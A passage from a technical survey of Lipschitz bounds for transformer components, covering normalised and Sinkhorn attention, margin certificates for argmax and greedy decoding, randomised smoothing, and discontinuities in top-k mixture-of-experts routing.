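of the weight in a row. LipschitzNorm has S = 1, so one of five neighbours can receive up to 65% of the weight, but one of 1,000 tokens can receive only 0.7%.

Multiplying the rescaled scores by S lets attention concentrate more on particular tokens but raises the bound to e^S √(m/n) + S√8. For one of 1,000 tokens to receive half the weight, S must be about 3.45, which gives a bound of about 41. Some growth with length is unavoidable here because many outputs can change when a single token changes.

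For transformers, where the queries also depend on the input, Dasoulas and colleagues divide the attention scores by the largest of uv, uw and vw, where u is the Frobenius norm of the query matrix, v is the length of the longest key, and w is the length of the longest value. This makes it even harder for the head to focus. With 1,000 queries of equal length, no score exceeds 0.032 in absolute value, so the weights in a row differ by at most 6.5% and the head computes nearly a plain average.

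In the LipschitzNorm paper's experiments, the method substantially improved graph attention networks and graph transformers with 10 to 30 layers. The gains matter most when a node's label depends on distant nodes, because each layer passes information only between neighbours.

### Scaled cosine attention

LipsFormer divides every query, key and value vector u by √(‖u‖² + ε). Its attention then computes

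outputᵢ = ν Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(τ qᵢ·kⱼ),

where ν and τ are fixed or learned numbers. The scores therefore lie between −τ and τ, and the values can't be far apart.

For positive ε, Qi and colleagues give the Euclidean bound

(2ν/√ε) · [N(N − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + N‖W_V‖],

which grows like N². This is much looser than necessary. If no token moves by more than δ, no normalised value moves by more than ‖W_V‖δ/√ε, and no score changes by more than τ(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)δ/√ε. Since the values are shorter than 1, the change in weights moves the output by at most ν times the largest change in score. In the per-token norm, the bound is therefore

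(ν/√ε) · [‖W_V‖ + τ(‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)],

which doesn't depend on N. For 1,000 tokens, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and every other constant equal to 1, this gives about 30,000 in the Euclidean norm, while the published bound is about 630 million.

Unlike query-key normalisation, normalising the values discards most of the information about how long each value vector was. Qi and colleagues aimed for a bound at the start of training and did not limit the weight matrices afterwards. With all of LipsFormer's changes, a small model built on the Swin vision transformer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs without warmup.

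### Doubly stochastic attention

When all N tokens attend to the same token, one column of the weight matrix sums to N, which causes the √N growth in the Euclidean norm. Sinkhorn attention prevents this by alternately rescaling rows and columns until each sums to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. A doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder tokens, so its spectral norm is 1. With the weights held fixed, averaging the values therefore never increases the Euclidean norm of a perturbation to the values.

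Pethick derived a bound that also covers changes in the weights. The block starts with a non-expansive normaliser and scales its scores to lie between −S and S. Its Euclidean bound is

(1 + 2S·e^(4S)) ‖W_V‖ ‖W_O‖

for all inputs and any sequence length. The proof first shows that two weights in the same row differ by a factor of at most e^(4S), so no weight exceeds e^(4S)/(N − 1 + e^(4S)). This number also limits how much the weight matrix can change for a given change in the scores. It shrinks like 1/N, which cancels a factor of N from the combined size of the scores and values.

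If ‖W_V‖ and ‖W_O‖ are both 1, the bound is about 1.3 for S = 0.1, 110 for S = 1 and 12,000 for S = 2. With S = 1 and 1,000 tokens, no attention weight can exceed about 5%.

The theorem assumes that the alternating rescaling has converged. A program that stops after a few rounds produces a matrix whose rows or columns don't quite add up to 1, and whose spectral norm can exceed 1.

Sinkhorn attention also doesn't work with the causal mask of a language model. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. Each column must also sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first. The second token must then put all its weight on itself, and so on. The only doubly stochastic matrix that satisfies the mask is therefore the identity, so no information passes between tokens.

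### Scaling by 1/d

Attention usually divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. For random vectors whose entries have variance 1, the dot product is typically about √d in size, so the score is about 1. But if the query and key point in the same direction and each has RMS entry 1, their dot product is d and the score is √d, which is 8 for d = 64.

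Large and colleagues divide by d instead, which keeps the score between −1 and 1 when queries and keys have RMS entry at most 1. A change in the query or key then changes each score by no more than the RMS size of that change. If the values also have RMS entry at most 1, the resulting shift in weights moves the output by no more than the change in the scores. The output therefore moves by at most the sum of the changes in the query, key and value, measured in the per-token RMS norm. Newhouse and colleagues multiply the output by 1/3, because all three usually come from the same token. The head then has a Lipschitz bound of 1 if the weight matrices have RMS operator norm at most 1. Large and colleagues also bound the second derivative of attention by 3, before the factor of 1/3 is applied.

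These bounds require bounded inputs. If tokens can have an RMS entry of up to R and the weight matrices have norm 1, the same argument gives a bound of (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 1 at R = 1 but 67 at R = 10. At R = 1, the scores lie between −1 and 1, so a single token among 1,000 can receive at most 0.7% of the attention, as with LipschitzNorm. Weight matrices with larger norms or an extra factor on the scores would let attention focus more on one token, but would also increase the bound.

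### Attention as a gradient step

The designs above bound the attention head, but a standard residual connection then adds 1 to the bound. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, construct a layer that includes the residual connection and still has a bound of 1 with respect to the token it updates. For a token x and context tokens y₁, …, y_N, the layer computes

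x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ Ayⱼ, with Pⱼ ∝ exp(x·Ayⱼ).

Unlike an ordinary head, it subtracts the weighted average and uses the same matrix A for both the scores and the values.

These changes turn the layer into one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on the function

λ(x) = log((1/N) Σⱼ exp(x·Ayⱼ)).

This function is a smooth version of the highest score and is convex in x. A small enough gradient descent step on such a function never moves two points further apart.

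The Jacobian with respect to x shows how small η must be. It is I − η·Cov, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. If no Ayⱼ is longer than M, the eigenvalues of Cov lie between 0 and M², so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between 1 − ηM² and 1. They all stay between −1 and 1 if

0 ≤ η ≤ 2/M².

The proof needs the same matrix in both places because using different matrices would replace the covariance matrix with one that might not be symmetric or have non-negative eigenvalues.

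For example, suppose the context is the numbers −10 and 10, with A = 1. The largest permitted step size η is 0.02, and the layer then computes x − 0.2·tanh(10x). Its slope is −1 at x = 0 and rises towards 1 as |x| grows. With η = 1, the slope at 0 would be −99.

The step size also limits how far attention can move a token. The weighted average has length at most M, so one layer moves x by at most 2/M. In the example, this limit is 0.2, even though the context tokens have length 10. Longer context vectors therefore have less influence per layer, and moving a token far takes many layers.

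The bound of 1 applies when only x changes. Furuya and colleagues measure changes in the context with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into another. The layer also has a Lipschitz bound in this distance if all tokens belong to a compact set. The constant from their proof doesn't depend on N, but it grows exponentially with the size of the scores. On a ball of radius R with ‖A‖R² = 10 and the largest permitted step, it is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

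If x is one of the N context tokens, moving x by δ changes the context by at most δ/N. With a context bound of C, the output for x then moves by at most (1 + C/N)δ.

#### The approximation theorem

Furuya and colleagues prove that, in one sense, a network built only from such layers is not too restricted to represent many useful functions. Their network alternates the attention layer with the feed-forward layer x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which has a global Lipschitz bound of 1 if 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖². A linear map before the first layer can increase the number of features, and another after the last layer produces a single number.

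Let F be a function of a context and a token that outputs one number. The theorem assumes that:

- all tokens lie in a fixed compact set;
- F has Lipschitz bound 1 in the token for every fixed context;
- F has Lipschitz bound C in the context, in the Wasserstein-1 distance, for every fixed token, where C is any positive number.

Then, for any error δ > 0, some network of this form satisfies the same two Lipschitz bounds and differs from F by at most δ everywhere. The result holds for contexts of any length.

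The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for Lipschitz functions, which requires the class to contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its networks. To build these, Furuya and colleagues run two networks side by side on separate coordinates. A single attention layer can't compute attention for both networks, because its weights would mix their two sets of scores. The construction therefore uses two layers in a row, each of which changes only one set of coordinates.

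For any two different inputs and any two values close enough to respect the Lipschitz bounds, the theorem also requires a network that takes those values at those inputs. If the inputs have different contexts, an attention layer with equal weights gives such a network by averaging a suitable function over the context. Taking minima and then maxima of finitely many such networks gives an approximation to F.

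The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but gives no limit on its width or depth. Not every network of this form satisfies the bounds, because the linear maps at the start and end can have any norm. The theorem therefore applies only to networks whose overall bounds are 1 and C. Furuya and colleagues have not extended the result to outputs with several entries, because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum.

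The permitted step size depends on M, which differs from layer to layer and is hard to compute exactly. On a ball of radius R, η = 2/(‖A‖R)² is always safe but may be much smaller than necessary. Furuya and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2026 submission that builds attention from proximal maps, which are implicit gradient steps. For a convex function, an implicit step of any size never increases the distance between two inputs.

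### Which forms need bounded inputs

Sinkhorn attention has a global Lipschitz bound only because Pethick's block includes a normaliser. A non-expansive normaliser would also give attention with 1/d scaling a global bound.

The gradient step is harder to fix. Normalising only the context tokens would limit M in every layer and give the step a bound of 1 in x for all x. But the scores x·Ayⱼ and the step's sensitivity to the context would still grow with x.

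| Attention form | Inputs with a bound | Growth with length N | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | all | log N (maximum norm), √N log N (Euclidean) | W_Q = W_K |
| LipschitzNorm | all | none (Euclidean) | little focus in long sequences |
| Scaled cosine | all, if ε > 0 | none (per-token) | factor of 1/√ε |
| Sinkhorn with normaliser | all | none (Euclidean) | no causal mask |
| 1/d scaling | bounded only | none (per-token) | RMS entry at most 1 for a bound of 1 |
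| Gradient step | bounded only | none (token or context changed separately) | same matrix for scores and values, small steps |

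## Argmax, classification and token choice

Argmax takes a list of scores and returns the position of the highest one. Classifiers use it to turn scores into a label, and language models can use it to choose the next token. It has no Lipschitz bound because its output jumps when a different score becomes the highest.

### Why labels jump

We can measure distances between labels by writing label c as the vector e_c, which has a 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the scores (h, 0) give the output (1, 0), and the scores (0, h) give (0, 1). The scores are √2·h apart and the outputs are √2 apart, so the ratio is 1/h, which grows without limit as h approaches 0.

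Every classifier that assigns at least two different labels has the same problem if its inputs form a connected set, such as a ball. The label must switch somewhere along any path between two inputs with different labels, so there are inputs with different labels arbitrarily close together. Because the labels can't be Lipschitz, Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz when its scores are. Bounding the inputs helps only if all inputs in the smaller region have the same label.

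Text is not a connected set. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another, so two different strings are always at least 1 apart. Every labelling of text therefore has the Lipschitz bound √2 in this distance, but the bound is useless because it allows a single edit to change the label. A useful guarantee again has to come from the scores. LipsLev, a method by Luo and colleagues, trains convolutional text classifiers with a bound of 1 in Levenshtein distance, so that a large enough margin ensures the label cannot change within a given number of edits.

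The highest score has Lipschitz constant 1, as with max-pooling, but its position, the argmax, is not Lipschitz. If the scores change from (1.001, 1) to (1, 1.001), the maximum stays at 1.001 while the argmax moves from the first position to the second.

### The margin certificate

The standard solution is to keep the scores Lipschitz and check how far the highest score is ahead. Suppose the score function F has Euclidean Lipschitz bound L. At input x, let c be the predicted class and let m be the margin, the gap between its score and the runner-up's. Then no change to the input of length less than

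m/(√2·L)

can change the label.

This follows from comparing class c with any other class j. The difference between their scores is (e_c − e_j)·F(x), and e_c − e_j has length √2. If the input changes by δ, the scores change by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖, so the difference changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The difference is at least m before the change, so it stays positive as long as √2·L‖δ‖ < m. This holds for every j, so class c keeps the highest score. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives this result and uses it to train classifiers with larger certified regions.

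For example, if L = 1 and the margin is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. This radius can be the exact distance to the nearest label change. If the input is a single number x and the two scores are x/√2 and −x/√2, then L = 1 and the margin at x = 0.5/√2 is 0.5. The label changes when x passes 0, so the distance to the change equals the certified radius.

Luo and colleagues prove that the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p) with the p-norm on both inputs and scores. It is 2 in the maximum norm, where one score can fall by the full norm of the score change while another rises by as much. It is 1 in the 1-norm, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most that norm.

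A margin indicates robustness only if L is known. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

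The certificate should use the logits, the scores before softmax, since softmax doesn't change their order. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so if the logits have the bound L, the probabilities have the bound L/2. But the margin between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius they give is at most √2/L. With L = 1 and a margin of 10 between the logits, the certified radius is 7.07 using the logits and at most 1.41 using the probabilities.

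When the last layer is linear, using its individual rows instead of its spectral norm can give a larger certified radius. Let w_c and w_j be the rows for the predicted class c and a rival class j, and let K be a Lipschitz bound for the network before that layer. The difference between the two scores has the Lipschitz bound ‖w_c − w_j‖K, which is never larger than √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer times K. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals, of the score difference divided by this bound. The runner-up doesn't always determine the radius, because a class with a lower score can have a row farther from w_c and therefore a larger bound.

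A local Lipschitz bound can also certify the prediction, but only within the region where the bound holds. If L_r is valid on a ball of radius r around the input, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/(√2·L_r). *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) makes this point about language models that generate continuous vectors and then decode them into tokens.

The certificate proves that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a classifier confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it makes the same mistake on nearby images. A small certified radius doesn't prove that the classifier labels a nearby input differently, because L may be a loose bound.

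### Greedy text generation

In greedy decoding, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats. Each choice is an argmax, and the chosen token becomes part of the input to every later step, so changing one token can change the rest of the text.

Rounding alone can flip a token when two scores nearly tie. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* when they switched models between two 16-bit number formats. On mathematics problems, 59 of 100 responses from the small model TinyLlama diverged. Of these, 24 also differed in length, by an average of 34 tokens.

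To certify a whole response, the margin argument must hold at every step. Suppose the vectors that represent the prompt change by δ. At step t, let mₜ be the margin and let Lₜ be a Lipschitz bound on the scores as a function of the prompt vectors, with the earlier response tokens held fixed. The response is unchanged if

‖δ‖ < mₜ/(√2·Lₜ) for every step t.

The proof goes one token at a time. The first token stays the same, so at the second step only the prompt vectors have changed, and the same argument applies. The certified radius for the response is the smallest radius at any step. For example, if every Lₜ is 1 and the margin is 5 at 199 steps and 0.01 at one, the radius is 0.007, although the other steps would allow 3.5.

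Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, faced the same difficulty with a different threat, an attacker who alters training examples. They point out that a certificate for one token assumes the earlier tokens are fixed, so the guarantee for a sequence is the minimum over its tokens. They trained 20 models on separate parts of the data, chose each token by majority vote, and used the lead in votes as the margin. Under the best voting scheme, the certified part of a response averaged about 8 tokens against one altered example and about 1 token against nine.

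Training can increase the margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, penalised small gaps between the top two logits. This led to 35% fewer token flips from rounding but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Near ties can still occur, so the penalty gives no guarantee against flips.

### Hard attention

Argmax can also occur inside a network. In unique-hard attention, defined in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024), each token puts all its attention on a single position with the highest score. The output is that position's value vector, so it jumps to another value vector when a different position gets the highest score.

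Suppose a query q attends to two tokens, one whose key and value are both −1 and one whose key and value are both 1. The scores are −q and q, so hard attention outputs −1 for negative q and 1 for positive q. Softmax attention outputs tanh(q) instead, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Splitting the attention equally between tied positions doesn't remove the jump, because the output still goes from −1 to 0 to 1 as q passes through zero.

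Softmax attention has a Lipschitz bound when its inputs are bounded. Hard attention has none even then, because the jump in this example occurs with keys and values of length 1 and a query near zero. In training, gradient descent can't use argmax to improve the scores because, as *SparseMAP* (2018) notes, argmax is constant between ties, so its slope there is zero.

### Softmax with a temperature

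Softmax with a low temperature T is a continuous approximation to argmax, at the price of a large constant, 1/(2T). How low T must be depends on the gap g between the highest score and the next. With n scores, all the rivals together receive at most (n − 1)e^(−g/T) of the weight. To keep this below ε, it is enough to choose

T ≤ g/(ln(n − 1) + ln(1/ε)),

which matches a lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025). For 1,000 scores, a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, T must be about 0.0087, which gives softmax a constant of about 58. Halving the gap doubles the constant. At an exact tie between two leaders, softmax gives them equal weights at every temperature. No continuous function can do much better, because argmax switches two weights between 0 and 1 at the tie, and any continuous replacement must be wrong by at least about 1/2 somewhere nearby.

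A language model can also sample the next token from the softmax probabilities instead of choosing the token with the highest logit. The sampled token is still discrete, but its probabilities change continuously with the logits. If no logit moves by more than ε, the probability that the next token belongs to a given set changes by at most ε/(2T), where T is the softmax temperature. For a response of N tokens, the probability of any set of responses changes by at most Nε/(2T), provided no logit moves by more than ε after any possible beginning of the response. With T = 1, ε = 0.001 and N = 200, the probability that the response contains a particular phrase can change by at most 0.1.

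### Sparsemax

Sparsemax turns scores into probabilities by choosing the probability vector closest to them in Euclidean distance. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives the solution as

pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Despite its name, sparsemax approximates argmax rather than the maximum, so *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls it sparseargmax.

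The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of sparsemax is 1. Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of probability vectors, which is convex, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. No smaller constant works, because raising one score by h and lowering another by h changes their probabilities by the same amounts while all the probabilities stay positive.

Sparsemax has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives the highest score all the weight when it leads by at least 1, however many other scores there are. Softmax at temperature T = 1/2 has the same constant, but with a lead of 1 it gives the highest score 88% of the weight when there is one other score and only 0.7% when there are 999 others, all equal.

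Dividing the scores by T < 1 reduces the lead at which the top score gets full weight. The required lead becomes T, and the Lipschitz constant rises to 1/T. *Sparsegen-lin*, a variant from *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018), does the same with a parameter λ and has constant 1/(1 − λ).

The exact zeros make training harder, because a small change in the score of a position with zero weight usually has no effect, so the gradient for that score is zero. Replacing softmax with sparsemax also doesn't give dot-product attention a global Lipschitz bound, because with the one-dimensional tokens 0, −s and s used earlier, the slope still grows like s².

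### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness certificate for any classifier, even one that has no Lipschitz bound or outputs only labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier's prediction as the label the original classifier is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every entry of the input.

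Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier gives a particular label to the noisy input. p(x) is continuous even though the classifier's label can change abruptly, because a small change in x changes the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly. Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has the Lipschitz bound 1/σ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The proof considers a small step in a direction u of length 1. Write the noise as σZ, where Z has independent standard normal entries, and let h(x + σZ) be 1 if the noisy input gets the label and 0 otherwise. The slope of p in the direction u is

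(1/σ) · E[h(x + σZ)(u·Z)],

where E is the average over the noise. For a given value of p, this is largest if h is 1 exactly where u·Z is highest. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states this bound for any function with values between 0 and 1. Since Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p, the two factors of φ cancel and leave 1/σ.

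The margin argument now applies to the transformed probabilities. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound 1/σ applies to each label separately. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is valid if only these two probabilities are known about the classifier.

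For a neural network, p_A can't be computed exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. This took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card. They also allowed a 0.1% chance that the procedure would return too large a radius, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

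Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius at this confidence level is only about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies it is about 2.5σ, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the noise also makes the images harder to classify.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The procedure abstains if no label is far enough ahead in the sample. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

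The certified radius is calculated for the worst possible original classifier, whose labels switch abruptly at a flat boundary. If the original classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz bound, they can't change this abruptly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses such a bound to certify larger radii.

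## Top-k routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, but runs only a few of them on each token. This gives a model far more parameters without much more computation per token. Many large language models, including Mixtral, use these layers instead of ordinary feed-forward blocks. Because the choice of experts changes abruptly as the input varies, the layer has no Lipschitz bound, even on bounded inputs.

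For a token x and experts E₁, …, E_N, the layer works in four steps:

1. It computes a gating score zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for each expert, where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It applies softmax to those k scores, which gives gate weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. It runs the selected experts and returns the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

### The jump at a tie

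The selection stays the same until the score of the last selected expert, a, falls to the score of the first expert left out, b. At that point b replaces a. Their scores are equal, so softmax gives b the same weight g that a had, and the other weights don't change. The output therefore jumps by

g(E_b(x) − E_a(x)).

For example, suppose k = 2 and three experts have scores 2, 1 and 1. The layer always selects the first expert, and the other two tie for second place. The second selected expert has a weight of e/(e² + e), or about 0.27, so switching between the tied experts makes the layer's output jump by about 27% of the difference between their outputs. If their outputs are 10 apart, an arbitrarily small input change that causes the switch moves the layer's output by about 2.7.

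The last selected expert has the lowest score of the k, so its weight g is at most 1/k. With k = 1, g is 1, and the output jumps by the full difference between the two experts' outputs. Argmax is the case k = 1 in which each expert returns its own label vector. Some models instead apply softmax to all N scores and keep the k largest weights without rescaling them. The jump then has the same form, but g is smaller (0.21 in the example).

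The jump vanishes only where the two tied experts return the same output. A tie between two selected experts, or between two experts left out, causes no jump because it doesn't change the selection. A residual connection doesn't change the jump, since it only adds x to the output.

Away from ties, a margin argument like the one for classifiers applies. The selection at x cannot change within a distance of

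r = min (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where i ranges over the selected experts and j over the rest. Within that distance, the layer has a local Lipschitz bound if its experts do.

Removing the jumps would not give a global Lipschitz bound, because the layer multiplies gate weights by expert outputs that can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the layer has two experts, selects both, and one always returns zero, it is the sigmoid-gated unit described earlier. A Lipschitz bound therefore requires bounded inputs as well as a continuous router.

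### How close inputs are to a jump

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study where the jumps lie and how easily an input reaches one. They classify ties by the number of experts that share the cut-off score. In three dimensions, two-expert ties form flat walls, three-expert ties form the edges where walls meet, and four-expert ties form corners. In d dimensions, ties between j + 1 experts form pieces of flat surfaces of dimension d − j if the vectors wᵢ are linearly independent.

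These surfaces have no volume, but the region within ε of them does. In a large ball of radius R, the share of the volume within ε of a tie between j + 1 experts scales as (ε/R)ʲ. When ε/R is small enough, nearly all of the region close to a jump is close to a simple wall. With many experts, this ratio may have to be very small, since 128 experts form 42 times as many triples as pairs.

The region near the walls can still fill a substantial share of the ball. If a single wall cuts the ball through its centre, the share within ε of the wall is about √(2d/π) · ε/R when d is large. RMSNorm with gains of 1 limits tokens with 4,096 entries to R = 64, so about 0.8% of the ball lies within 0.01 of that wall. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs of experts, and each pair forms a wall wherever the two experts tie at the cut-off.

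Tran Huu and colleagues also modelled an input that follows Brownian motion. With probability 1, the input eventually reaches a jump, and the first jump it reaches is a two-expert tie. The gap between two experts' scores follows a one-dimensional Brownian motion, which almost surely reaches zero. A three-expert tie requires two independent gaps to be zero at the same moment, and Brownian motion in two or more dimensions almost surely never hits a given point.

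If the drift has variance 1 per unit of time in every direction, the probability that the input has reached a jump by time t is at least

2(1 − Φ(r/√t)),

where r is the distance to the nearest wall and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 32% at t = r² and 92% at t = 100r². As Tran Huu and colleagues note, adversarial changes may not resemble random drift. An attacker who knows the gating weights can move the input straight to the nearest wall. The theory also covers only the position of the jumps and not their size.

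### Smoothing the cut-off

Their remedy, SmoothSMoE, lets an expert fade in before it reaches the cut-off. Let c be the k-th highest score. Any expert with a score between c − ε and c joins the mixture, but the layer multiplies its softmax term exp(zᵢ) by

uᵃ/(uᵃ + (1 − u)ᵇ), where u = (zᵢ − c + ε)/ε.

This factor rises from 0 at the bottom of the strip to 1 at the cut-off. When two experts swap places at the cut-off, the factor is 1 for both, so the weights do not jump. With scores 2, 1 and 1, for example, the weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, whichever of the tied experts ranks higher.

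Tran Huu and colleagues prove that the smoothed layer is continuous if its experts are. They don't derive a Lipschitz bound, but one exists for their settings, a = 1 and b = 50, if ε is fixed, the inputs are bounded and the experts are Lipschitz. The bound can be large because most of the change happens in the bottom tenth of the strip with these settings. With scores 2, 1 and s and ε = 0.1, the third expert's weight is 0 at s = 0.9, 0.19 at s = 0.91, and 0.21 at s = 1. The slope of the factor with respect to the score reaches about 18/ε, so narrowing the strip makes the layer steeper.

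A wider strip activates more experts and requires more computation. Training therefore adjusts ε through an extra loss term, αε(K − k\*), where K is the average number of active experts, k\* is a target and α is a positive constant. Minimising this term lowers ε when K is above the target and raises it when K is below. The usual target is k + 0.5, or half an extra expert per token, which adds 25% to the expert computation for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 4.

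### Experiments with smoothing

Tran Huu and colleagues tested continuity in an image model with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They chose a boundary where the selected experts change and the output jumps by a large amount, then moved the input across it in ever smaller steps. The change in the output levelled off at a nonzero value with ordinary routing, but shrank to zero with smoothed routing and the same weights.

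They then trained language models with 16 experts per layer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives test perplexity, which measures prediction error (lower is better). For the altered text, they replaced 2.5% of the words with "AAA".

| Router | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 |
| ReLU gating (ReMoE) | 35.35 | 44.00 |
| Smoothed, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 |
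| Smoothed early in training, then top-2 | 34.62 | 43.18 |
| Top-4 | 33.88 | – |
| Smoothed, 4.5 experts on average | 33.30 | – |
| Top-5 | 33.41 | – |

The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, since the smoothed model with 4.5 experts did slightly better than top-5. But the difference is only 0.11, and results varied by nearly as much between training runs.

The results on altered text don't show that smoothing makes the model more robust. Replacing words raised perplexity by 24% with top-2 routing and by 25% with smoothing, so the smoothed model did better on altered text only because it was better on the original. Replacing a word also changes the input much more than a small step across a tie does.

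Smoothing seems to help mainly by improving training. In one variant, Tran Huu and colleagues gradually removed the smoothing and used ordinary top-2 routing for the last 20 of 80 epochs. The finished model has jumps again, but it kept about three quarters of the gain.

Gains on other tasks were mostly small:

- On enwik8, another Wikipedia dataset, the error fell from 1.153 to 1.122 bits per character.
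- On five language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the average score rose from 81.17 to 81.65 with k = 2 and from 81.14 to 81.73 with k = 4.
- On DomainBed, which tests image classifiers on kinds of images absent from training, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 66.84% to 67.4%. The largest gain was on wildlife photographs, from 45.4% to 47.5%, while accuracy on one dataset fell by 0.1 points.
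- In a vision-language model with 5.6 billion parameters, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 54.53 to 55.07, or to 54.98 when smoothing was used only in training.

### Other continuous routers

*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces top-k selection and softmax with a ReLU. An expert's gate weight is its score if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the weight reaches zero before the expert drops out. The number of active experts can vary between tokens, and training regulates the average. Wang and colleagues report that ReMoE consistently outperformed top-k routing across model sizes and numbers of experts, though in the comparison above its advantage was within the variation between runs. Tran Huu and colleagues object that an existing top-k model can't adopt ReLU gating without retraining its gate from scratch, and that the first phase of this training takes nearly as much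 compute as training a dense model.

Soft MoE, introduced in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), mixes tokens instead of selecting experts. Each expert processes weighted averages of all the input tokens, with weights that vary continuously with the input. This averaging is a problem for text generation, where a model must not use later tokens to compute the outputs for earlier ones. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves it for future work.

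SMEAR takes a weighted average of all the experts' parameters and runs the single expert that results, according to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024). In one image-classification comparison, it was 1.5% more accurate than Soft MoE but processed nearly 10% fewer images in the same time. Tran Huu and colleagues consider SMEAR, like Soft MoE, unsuitable for text generation because it doesn't preserve the order of dependence between tokens. If the merging weights come from the whole sequence, later tokens affect earlier outputs. Merging separately for each token would avoid this, but the layer would then have to build a new expert for every token.

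A sparse projection can route each token separately. *LD-MoLE* (2025) replaces top-k with Sparsegen, the variant of sparsemax described earlier, in a model whose experts are small additions to pretrained weights. Gate weights again reach zero continuously.

Randomising k makes the jumps in the average output smaller but doesn't remove them. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, sample the number of active experts from values around k during training. For instance, if that number is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the average output has three cut-offs instead of one, and each jump is a third as large as it would be with that cut-off alone. In fine-tuning, the method raised average scores by 0.84 points for OLMoE-1B-7B and 2.02 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

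### The statistical cost of routing

Top-k routing is also discontinuous in its parameters. A small change in a router vector wᵢ moves the boundaries between experts, so an input near a boundary can switch experts. This can invalidate a common proof in learning theory that bounds a model's error after training on n examples. The proof replaces all possible parameter settings with a finite grid, assuming that nearby settings give nearly the same function, which top-k routing doesn't guarantee.

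Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, deal with this by counting the different selections a router can make on the training examples. For a mixture that uses all N experts, their bound on the squared error due to limited data is of order

(N·d_e + d_g)/n,

up to logarithmic factors, where d_e is the number of parameters per expert and d_g the number in the gate. Top-k routing adds a term of order

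D(log n + 2k·log(eN/k))/n,

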